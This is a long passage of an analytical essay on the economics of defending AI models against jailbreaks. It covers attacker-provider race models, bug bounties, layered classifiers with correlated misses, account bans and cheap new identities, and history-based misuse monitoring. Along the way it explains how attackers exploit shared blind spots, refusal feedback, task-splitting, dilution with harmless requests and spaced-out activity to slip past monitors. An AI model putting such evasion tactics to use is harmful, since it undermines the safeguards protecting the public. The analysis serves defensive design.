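| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 | 0 |

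The provider could stop the attacks, but the last part of the protection would cost more than the harm it prevents, so the provider does better to let the attacker succeed a third of the time. The attacker still expects a profit of about 0.27, down from 1 before the extra spending. The outcome is stable, with both sides keeping up some effort and neither making a mistake. Nearly all the benefit comes from repair, since the small amount of discovery in the best plan lowers the total by less than 0.01.

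The best plan depends on the prices. With these values of L and θ, spending nothing more is best if κ is at least 2 and η is at least 6. Deterrence is best if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25. In all other cases, the provider pays for more discovery, more repair or both, and attacks continue.

The outcome holds only if the provider is committed to its spending. Once the attacker has chosen an effort, the provider would save more than it lost by slightly cutting discovery or repair, because part of that spending was meant to discourage the attacker. If the two sides chose at the same time, the provider would buy no extra discovery and a repair rate of only about 1.31. The attacker would succeed 43% of the time, and the provider's total would rise to 3.23.

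L also includes only the harm the provider treats as its own. If that is a tenth of the total, L falls to 0.8. The first extra unit of discovery is then worth about 0.2 to the provider and the first unit of repair about 0.6. Both values are well below the units' prices, so the provider buys neither and the attacker succeeds half the time, an outcome that is just as stable.

Cheaper repair can reduce expected compromise time without making compromises less likely. As long as attacks continue and the provider is paying for both discovery and repair, a lower repair cost η leads it to buy more repair and less discovery, and the product mμ stays the same. Majumdar and Chavan compare two providers facing θ = 16, one free to improve both rates and the other with its repair rate fixed at 1. Both suffer a compromise with probability 0.58, so incident counts would not distinguish them, but the expected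 compromise time is 0.25 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

Repair matters most when attacks are cheap. When the attacker's cost per unit of effort is halved, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair, and the total is 4.10, compared with 6.57 from improving discovery alone. Some commercial models seem to be in this position, since Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for a few hundred dollars.

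Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, and none comes from data on real attacks. Their simulations closely matched the formulas (a compromise probability of 0.498 against a predicted 0.5), but the simulations draw waiting times from the same assumptions, so they test the algebra and not the model's realism.

### When the attacker pays, and when the gain arrives

The attacker in this model pays for the whole search in advance. That fits someone who builds an automated tool or buys a batch of accounts. Most searching for jailbreaks is probably closer to pay-as-you-go, with time and usage charges adding up until the searcher succeeds or gives up. If c is the price of a unit of effort per month, and the search ends when either side finds the weakness, the attacker's expected payoff becomes

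a(rv/μ − c)/(ra + m).

Whether the attacker's expected profit is positive doesn't depend on m. A faster provider is more likely to find a weakness first, but it also ends the race sooner, so the attacker's expected gain and expected spending shrink in the same proportion. Discovery therefore still prevents compromises but no longer deters attackers from trying.

The model also assumes that the attacker's gain builds up for as long as the exploit works. A criminal group that uses a jailbreak every day fits that description. Someone who wants one set of instructions gets the whole value, V, from the first success, and a repair the next morning takes none of it away. The conditions for deterrence in the four cases are:

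| | Gain builds up while the exploit works | Whole gain arrives at once |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker pays in advance | mμ ≥ vr/c | m ≥ Vr/c |
| Attacker pays while searching | μ ≥ vr/c | c ≥ Vr, whatever m and μ are |

Majumdar and Chavan solve only the top left case. The bottom right case is the most worrying, because neither discovery nor repair can deter the attacker. The provider has to make the search harder with stronger classifiers, or riskier with a real chance of a ban. This case seems to fit the most dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, where a single complete answer may be enough. Fast repair is a better investment against cyberattacks that need the model's help for weeks.

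The race also involves only one weakness. An attacker who can run ten such races at once, each with an independent 0.29 chance of success, will win at least one about 97% of the time, and one win may be enough if it yields a universal jailbreak.

The assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs matters less here than in the review game, where a small error could end deterrence altogether. Suppose the provider buys just enough protection to deter an attacker with θ = 4, but v is 5 instead of 4. Then θ = 5, the attacker makes a small effort and succeeds 11% of the time, and the provider's expected loss is 0.49. The loss grows gradually with the size of the error because the attacker can choose any level of effort, whereas the user in the review game could only attempt or refrain.

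### Whether the weaknesses ever run out

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a provider that keeps testing will eventually close every weakness. They leave prices and attackers' choices out of this part of the analysis. They assume that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given open weakness, that the provider repairs whatever it finds before the next round, and that later updates never reopen a weakness.

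A given weakness is then still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. With N weaknesses, the probability that any of them is still open is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. A finite set of weaknesses therefore eventually closes with probability 1, in at most N/ε rounds on average.

That last bound is very loose. With 100 weaknesses and ε = 0.05, it allows 2,000 rounds, but a sharper version of the same argument gives an average of at most about 110. After 185 rounds, the chance that any weakness is still open is below 1%. At one round a week, 185 rounds take about three and a half years, which is longer than most models stay in service.

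Weaknesses can be closed much faster when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tests one of the 100 weaknesses at random. If each repair closes only the weakness tested, closing them all takes about 519 rounds on average. If the weaknesses form ten families of ten and each repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

The provider can reduce its testing over time, but not too quickly. If the chance of finding a particular weakness is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the provider will eventually find it. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the provider has a 50% chance of never finding it.

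The guarantee weakens when new weaknesses keep appearing. Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible, and if this never stops, the provider can eventually fix each weakness and still have others open at every moment. Suppose that two new weaknesses appear each week and the provider finds each open one with probability 0.05 per week. A weakness then stays open for 20 weeks on average, so about 40 are open at any time. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve that number, but waiting longer would not bring it to zero.

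### Whether repairs work and last

Providers try to confirm that their repairs work. OpenAI, for example, reproduces each jailbreak reported against GPT-5.6, mitigates it and tests again. But outsiders can't always check the result. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

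Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the only cost of repair is the money the provider spends, so the model would leave out these false alarms, which are a reason to leave some minor weaknesses open.

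A repair that stops a technique 99% of the time may not be enough to call the weakness closed. If each try were independent, a user who tried the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To allow for randomness, Majumdar and Chavan count an attack as covered when its success rate is below a chosen threshold, but the right threshold depends on how many tries a user gets before being suspended.

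The evidence that repairs generalise is weaker. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI mitigated each of them, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The repairs seem to have closed individual weaknesses rather than whole families of them, although the same pattern could appear if the tester became more capable each round. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a basic ability of the model. For those, the chance that a repair works stays close to zero for a long time. A moderate failure rate weakens the theorem less. If each repair works half the time and failed repairs do no harm, the bound on the average time doubles.

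Protection can also disappear later. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's earlier safety training. They propose a stricter routine than OpenAI's reruns of old jailbreaks, in which every update to an input filter must block all the attacks on a growing list and accept all the harmless requests on another. The second list matters because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test containing only attacks. Majumdar and Chavan built a small version with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Passing the test doesn't prove that a filter will block attacks that aren't on the list.

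### How fast providers repair

Only a few repair times are public. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives a repair time of one business day. These were partly ordinary software flaws, which are often easier to fix than a model's behaviour. The same post describes OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute on biological misuse, which included more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August and meetings about once a week, but it doesn't give repair times for the problems reported.

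Fable 5 took longer. Anthropic suspended access on June 12, 2026, after the US government imposed export controls because of the Amazon report, and restored it on July 1. Those 19 days included talks with the government and the training and testing of the classifier, so they are an upper limit on how long the repair took after the suspension. Nobody could exploit the weakness while the model was unavailable. A provider can always reach a very high μ by switching off the service, but then every legitimate user loses access too.

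The incident also shows that a provider's losses may depend little on what attackers gain. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave almost no advantage to an attacker with access to those models. The bypass still led to the loss of nearly three weeks of service.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines that US federal agencies follow for software flaws: 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade, depending on how exposed the system is and how much damage an attacker could do. AI developers have no such common deadlines. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

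A modeller can't convert a published repair time directly into μ, because published times start when somebody reports the weakness, while μ is based on the time since an attacker first exploited it. If a provider takes 30 days to notice a jailbreak and one day to fix it, the exploit lasts 31 days, and a repair team that works twice as fast saves only half a day. The provider may therefore gain more by spending on monitoring than on faster repair. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the study and mitigation of jailbreaks as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days, despite some customers' objections.

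In the same statement, Anthropic says it doesn't think any provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect successful attacks quickly. This roughly matches the mathematical model's plan of paying for both discovery and repair while attacks continue, though the company may have arrived at it without any such calculation.

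### Who searches on the provider's behalf

A provider can raise m using its own computers, paid testers, or reports from outsiders. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost over $1.4 million.

Bounties appear cheaper. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the first person to find a universal jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry would win $25,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same for five questions about biology, and OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 that July. If one discovery took testers a combined 1,736 hours, as in the tests of Anthropic's newest classifiers, $50,000 would average about $29 an hour, which is low pay for experts, particularly since most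 of them would get nothing.

The provider pays a bounty only after a success, so unlike in the model, it doesn't need to commit money in advance, but it does have to read the reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support disclosure programmes for safeguard weaknesses but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take considerable resources, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

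Outsiders often have nowhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, where they have any. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both authors have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The exclusions are public record, though, and in the model they keep m lower than it needs to be while saving almost no money.

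Legal risk may explain some of the silence. If a developer fails to act on a written report, that report could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the provider always gains from finding a weakness because finding it also closes it. But if finding a weakness creates a liability until the repair is done, a provider that repairs slowly may prefer not to find it.

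Participants in both companies' bounty programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements, which cover even weaknesses that the company has since repaired. It isn't clear that someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI under these terms may tell Google that it also works on Gemini. One provider's discovery therefore does little to protect the others, and an attacker can use the same jailbreak on their models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets participants report to other affected companies, but doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would alert all affected developers at once, give them a limited time to repair the weakness before researchers could disclose it, and publish each model's repair times. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute,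 has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988. Published repair times would give modellers their first systematic data on part of μ.

Better bounty terms could attract new testers and also win over people who might otherwise sell the jailbreaks they find. In the example with m = μ = 1 and θ = 4, hiring a new tester who raises m to 1.25 reduces the probability of compromise from 0.50 to 0.44. If a bounty instead wins over someone who was searching for the attacker, r also falls from 1 to 0.75, and the probability drops to 0.35.

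## Counting the protection that several layers give together

In the race for a weakness, a provider's safeguards are a single barrier, but in practice a request usually has to get past several: an input classifier, the assistant's own training, an output classifier and, later, account review. How much these layers stop together depends on whether they miss the same attempts.

### When miss rates multiply

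Suppose three layers each let through one misuse attempt in ten. If their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer doesn't change the chance of getting past the next, then one attempt in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the arithmetic behind layering, and notes that the result needs correcting when the failures aren't independent.

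Now suppose that 2% of attempts fall into a blind spot that all three layers share, such as a kind of request missing from all their training data. These attempts always succeed, so the share of all attempts that succeed is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Testing each layer separately would hide this, because each would let through 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8% of attempts, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.16%, about a thirteenth of the true figure.

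The blind spot also changes what the provider should pay for next:

| Change | Share getting through | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10% | 48 |
| Add a fourth layer with the same blind spot | 2.01% | 50 |
| Halve each layer's other misses | 2.01% | 50 |
| Halve the blind spot | 1.10% | 91 |
| Add a layer that stops half of all attempts, including those in the blind spot | 1.05% | 95 |

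The layer in the last row is far less accurate than the others, but it adds more protection than a fourth copy of them would, because it fails on different attempts.

These figures describe users who haven't yet found the blind spot. Once somebody finds and shares it, users can aim every attempt at it, and the three layers will stop almost none of them. A calculation based on a fixed mix of attempts is therefore only a starting point for analyzing a game in which users choose what to try.

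Failures can also coincide without any shared flaw, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of all attempts have a 19% chance of getting past each layer and the other half have a 1% chance. Each layer still lets through 10% of attempts on average. But even if the layers fail independently on any given attempt, about 0.34% of attempts get past all three ((0.19³ + 0.01³)/2), which is more than three times the original estimate.

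### How much real layers overlap

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attempts that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, the miss rates multiply. With two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives 1% + 9% × ρ, so even a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint rate from 1% to 3.7%.

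Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but they both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

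Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln P / ln g.

Here P is the share that gets past every layer and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 independent layers. The three layers with a blind spot in the invented example are equivalent to about 1.8, and all four of Yang's main judges to less than two. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave between 1.26 and 1.43, so using judges from different companies didn't restore independence either.

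A layer's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much protection it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

The miss rate also depends on how referrals are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. The judge missed 1.4% of actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews the referrals, and in the review game a provider without commitment in some cases never reviews them.

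Fixed rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a separate collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the default rules don't target, so they aren't a general solution. Yang's tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the layers, and the data were too limited to establish that the rules and judges are independent. The results support choosing layers that work in different ways, but they can't be used to predict how well a combination will stop someone looking for attacks that all its layers miss.

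Alotaibi and Ahmed did test against attackers who adapted. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and used 100 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded on 74% of the requests without safeguards and on 3% with only a separate guard classifier, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. The best of the six alone let through 65%. When attackers faced the six one at a time, 47% of requests got past every one, but 57% got past the six combined. The combination therefore stopped 8 more requests than the best single safeguard, less than half the 18 that the separate tests suggested.

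Much of the overlap seems to come from differences between the requests. Across two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, success on each request had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The strength of a layer also depends on the attack. The guard classifier that let through 3% in the main test let through 19% under a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget. A modeller should therefore treat a miss rate as specific to one safeguard and one attack strategy.

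Layers can also cause more false refusals together than they do separately. In a set of harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards running alone, but the assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they cause refusals that neither causes by itself. A provider that added up each layer's false refusals would have missed these.

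### What a refusal reveals

In the earlier example of three independent layers with no blind spot, a user who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 1/0.001 = 1,000 attempts on average. A user who can recognise partial progress and keep it can solve one layer at a time, which takes an average of 10 attempts per layer, or about 30 in total. A fourth layer would raise the first user's average to 10,000 attempts but add only 10 to the second user's.

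Even limited feedback can save most of the effort. If users can tell when they have passed the first layer but can't tell which of the other two blocked them, the search takes 10 + 100 = 110 attempts. Real searches probably fall between the extremes, because a change that helps with one layer may undo progress against another.

A provider can hide which layer caused a refusal by making all refusals look the same and take the same time. But benign users then learn less too. A biologist who doesn't know why a request failed can't easily correct a misunderstanding, so the provider may want to explain refusals only through an appeals process or to verified customers.

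Uniform refusals protect a system much less when its blind spot is large. With the 2% blind spot, a user needs only about 48 attempts, even without feedback. Reducing the blind spot and hiding partial progress therefore work best together.

### How account review raises the price of searching

Account review is usually too slow to stop the attempt that triggers it, but it can make failures expensive. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a suspension. With three independent layers and no feedback, the probability that a user succeeds before losing the account is

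0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%.

If the user can recognise and keep partial progress, the probability is (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01))³, or about 77%. With the 2% blind spot and no feedback, it is about 68%. The same review policy can therefore be a serious or minor obstacle, depending on the fast layers in front of it.

Feedback also makes the search cheaper. If each suspended account costs $50 to replace, a user would lose about ten accounts, or $500, per success without feedback, but only about $14 on average with it. If the provider halves one layer's miss rate, the search without feedback takes 2,000 attempts and the expected loss rises to about $1,000. The user's expected loss from getting caught therefore depends on the fast layers as well as on the reviewers.

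Some benign users would be suspended too. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its newest classifiers, someone who makes 10,000 harmless requests would expect five refusals and have about a 5% chance of suspension, so a provider would need to check such accounts carefully before suspending them. Reviews triggered by refusals also miss users who already have a working jailbreak and are never refused, so providers should also review some accounts at random.

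Anthropic says it keeps records of requests to its most capable models partly because some attacks involve hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, which can be detected only by looking at many requests together.

### Judging histories instead of single requests

Some misuse causes no refusals because each request looks harmless by itself, but a user's history can help reveal it. Suppose a classifier marks 10% of the requests in a harmful project as mildly suspicious, compared with 2% of benign requests. Blocking every suspicious request would stop little of the project and annoy many benign users. If the provider instead flags anyone with at least four suspicious requests among their last 40, and requests are independent, it will flag about 58% of users working on harmful projects and only 0.8% of benign users.

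The calculation depends on how many of the recorded requests belong to the project. If only ten of the last 40 do, the chance of a flag falls from 58% to about 7%. A longer record would help detect the project, but it would also gather more false alarms about benign users, so the provider would have to raise the threshold. Diluting a project with other requests also takes the user time and money.

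*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this kind of misuse. It measures how much a protected, capable model adds to what a user could do with a weaker, unprotected one, and how easily a provider could detect the activity. To separate the two models, the researchers looked for questions that the weak model gets wrong, that safety-trained models refuse, and that capable models could answer if they did not refuse. About 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity.

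When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the work into smaller requests raised the figure to 50.6%. Guessing would account for part of this, and answering test questions correctly falls far short of completing a harmful project. But the gap shows that a high refusal rate for complete requests can greatly overstate a model's protection.

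Brown and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama-3-70B scored 0.71 when it judged requests one at a time and 0.86 when it judged a user's history. A smaller classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that a detector needs considerable ability to use the extra context.

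Keeping each user's most suspicious requests worked better than keeping only the most recent ones, because newer harmless requests could push suspicious ones out of the record. Heavy dilution with harmless requests still caused many false alarms. The method also assumes that the provider can connect all of a user's requests, which is harder if the user has several accounts.

### Monitoring data that the provider doesn't keep

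Histories require storage, and many businesses don't want an AI company to store their data. Under zero data retention, the provider checks each request and then discards it. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that it considered this insufficient for its most capable models because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. This was a further reason it retained customers' data for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

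On November 23, 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems look for patterns across requests. The system reports a possible threat to the customer's security team as a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the related data.

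In the review game, this makes the customer the player who decides whether to investigate, and it pays its own staff to do so. Its interests match Anthropic's when an outsider has stolen its credentials, a case that is hard to spot from single requests. They match less well if an employee's misuse would mainly hurt other people. In the earlier example, a review costs 1, misuse that escapes it does 50 units of harm, and one flagged account in ten is misuse-seeking. If the customer bears only 5 of those 50 units, its expected loss from skipping a review is at most 0.5, which is less than the cost of the review, so it never reviews without outside pressure. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the wrong party.

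The tool also can't observe everything. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions. When Anthropic announced the design in September, it didn't disclose how long a period the automated analysis covers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the length of this period affects how much an attacker could hide by spacing out activity. Keeping it secret may help Anthropic by making such spacing harder to plan, but it also makes the protection harder for customers to judge.

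### Finding out which layer stopped an attack

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, proposed in October that testers record where each attack ends instead of reporting only a success rate. The proposal concerns attacks that reach an AI agent through other agents, not misuse by the agent's own user, but a provider could keep the same kind of record for jailbreaks. Across 900 test runs, the outcomes were:

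| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the surrounding software blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The 27% success rate alone doesn't show how the other 73% of attacks failed. The 9.1% in the third row also makes the surrounding software look weaker than it was, because it is a share of all attacks. Only 325 attacks got past the model, and the software stopped 82 of them, about a quarter. If it had stopped half, the overall success rate would have fallen to about 18%.

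The breakdown also explains differences between agent programs running the same five models. With OpenClaw, the model refused 35% of attacks and 24% succeeded. With Claude Code, the model refused 46%, but 45% succeeded. OpenClaw did better overall because 41% of attacks against it failed after the model had begun to comply, compared with 9% for Claude Code. For one combination of attack and model, no attacks on OpenClaw succeeded even though the model never refused at the start. A single change to the software might have exposed that system completely, and the success rate of zero would not show this risk.

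Han designed the attacks to produce a variety of outcomes, so the percentages don't estimate how common each outcome is in practice. The method also credits only the layer that ended each attack. If the model refuses, the test can't show whether the software would have caught the same attack. To measure the overlap, testers need a verdict from every layer on every attempt, as in Yang's study, or at least on a sample of attempts. For an output classifier, this means having an unrestricted copy of the model generate the answer in a secure test environment, because a refusal contains nothing harmful for the classifier to detect.

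## Repeated play: account bans, new identities and reputation

Account review deters misuse only if users mind losing their accounts. In the review game, that loss was fixed at 12. When users return day after day, the loss depends on what they still expected to get from the account and how easily they can open another.

### When the threat of a ban deters misuse

Suppose a user gets a benefit w from legitimate use of the service in each period, and a single act of misuse would add g. The provider detects the act with probability p and, if it does, bans the account before the next period. The discount factor δ (delta) is the weight the user gives to the next period compared with this one. It reflects impatience and the chance that the user will stop needing the service.

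From the next period on, the account is worth δw + δ²w + δ³w and so on, which adds up to δw/(1 − δ). A banned user can give that up or pay c for a new identity and carry on, and will choose whichever costs less. Misuse therefore doesn't pay if

g ≤ p · min(δw/(1 − δ), c).

With w = 20 and δ = 0.9, future access is worth 180. If p = 0.5, the results are:

| Cost of a new identity | Loss from a ban | Highest gain deterred |
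|---|---|---|
| Impossible to replace | 180 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The same limit applies to a user who plans to misuse the account in every period until the ban. With g = 90 and an irreplaceable account, that plan has an expected value of (90 + 20)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 200, which equals the value of using the account honestly forever.

When a new identity costs 5, catching every act instead of half of them raises the largest gain from misuse that bans deter only from 2.5 to 5. Raising the cost to 100 while still catching half of them raises that gain to 50. Above 180, raising the cost further has no effect, because a banned user would rather leave than pay for a new identity.

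The value of access, w, should include only what the service offers beyond the next-best alternative. If a banned user could get 18 of the 20 from a rival provider, w falls to 2, future access is worth 18, and a ban deters only gains of up to 9. Users who expect to leave soon also have less to lose. With w back at 20 and δ = 0.5, future access is worth 20 instead of 180, and a user who is certain to leave next month loses nothing from a ban.

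### Users with no legitimate use

For someone who wants the service only for misuse, w is zero. The smaller of the two losses in the condition is then also zero, so the threat of losing legitimate access does not deter them, however good the detection is. As in the one-attacker model, an average does not show these users. If 90 users have w = 20 and ten have w = 0, the formula applied to the average of 18 predicts that a ban deters everyone whose gain is below 81, but the ten with w = 0 go ahead anyway.

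For these users, the cost of an identity is an entry price. Suppose a user gains 10 per period from misuse until the provider bans the account, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a ban probability of p = 0.5 per period. Each account then brings in 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18, so buying one is unprofitable only if it costs more than that. If p falls to 0.1, an account brings in about 53. Someone who needs only one successful act will buy an account whenever it costs less than that act is worth, and a later ban does not deter them.

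*Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) makes a similar distinction in file-sharing networks between malicious members, who upload corrupted data, and self-interested members, who want to download without contributing. The threat of worse service can change the behaviour of self-interested members because they value the service.

The provider must infer a user's type from the account's record. Huang, Meng and Jia (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems*, model this as a multi-stage Bayesian game in which the defender revises its beliefs about users at each stage and decides which prompts to check. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to users who seek misuse, and 10% of the requests from those accounts look suspicious, compared with 2% of requests from other accounts. Two suspicious requests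 in a row raise the probability that an account belongs to a user who seeks misuse from 1% to about 20%.

Clean requests lower the probability again, so a user who seeks misuse has a reason to send some. Huang and colleagues' model doesn't capture this, because its malicious users choose between benign and malicious prompts at random. A provider that rewards long, clean records therefore has to consider how easily someone could produce one.

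### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

A provider can't safely treat every new account as innocent, because it may belong to someone who was just banned. Returning under a new identity to escape a bad record is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much it harms everyone else.

In their model, members of an online community meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each period, a share α of members leaves and newcomers replace them. Members don't know beforehand when they will leave. Everyone can see the record attached to an identity but not who is behind it.

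If identities are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period, and almost nobody cheats deliberately. This arrangement fails if new identities are free, because a member can cheat, gain 1, and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose α = 0.1 and nobody makes mistakes. A member who cheats and returns under a new identity has a 90% chance of still being in the community in the next period. Dues then lower this member's payoff by 2 in a meeting with an established member, and by 1 in a meeting with another newcomer, whom the member could have exploited if still established. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, established members therefore have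 to cheat newcomers in 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%, of their meetings.

The community loses α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation, or about 5.3% in this case. If a quarter of members are new each period, it loses 14%. Charging dues only after someone has cheated would barely reduce this loss in a large community. Somebody cheats out of malice or makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always pay. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with a large population and a small rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues.

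In this community, established members receive part of what newcomers lose, but nobody receives the help an AI provider withholds from new accounts. Friedman and Resnick find that starting newcomers with low stakes is less efficient than dues paid to established members, so the formula probably understates the loss for an AI service.

An entry fee also makes identities expensive, but it affects people unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, α is again 0.1, and wealthy members care only a hundredth as much about each unit of money as poor ones. The fee has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to stop the wealthy from cheating and starting again. A poor member's expected time in the community is worth only 10 in total, so the fee keeps the poor out. Honest users would get a refundable deposit back, but they would still need the money up front. Friedman and Resnick prefer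 fees because deposits require a central authority to decide who forfeits them, but an AI provider already makes similar decisions when it bans people.

Another proposal is to issue identifiers that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies a single pseudonym, using cryptography that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. A banned user then can't get a new pseudonym under their own identity, and the provider never learns their name. They could still borrow or buy someone else's identity to get a second pseudonym.

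The scheme must also specify how widely each pseudonym applies. In the earlier example with a rival provider, if a shared pseudonym made a ban count at both companies, the threat of a ban would deter misuse that gains the user up to 90, rather than up to 9. But an innocent user who was banned by mistake would lose 180 rather than 18, and it would be easier to link activities that the user wants to keep separate.

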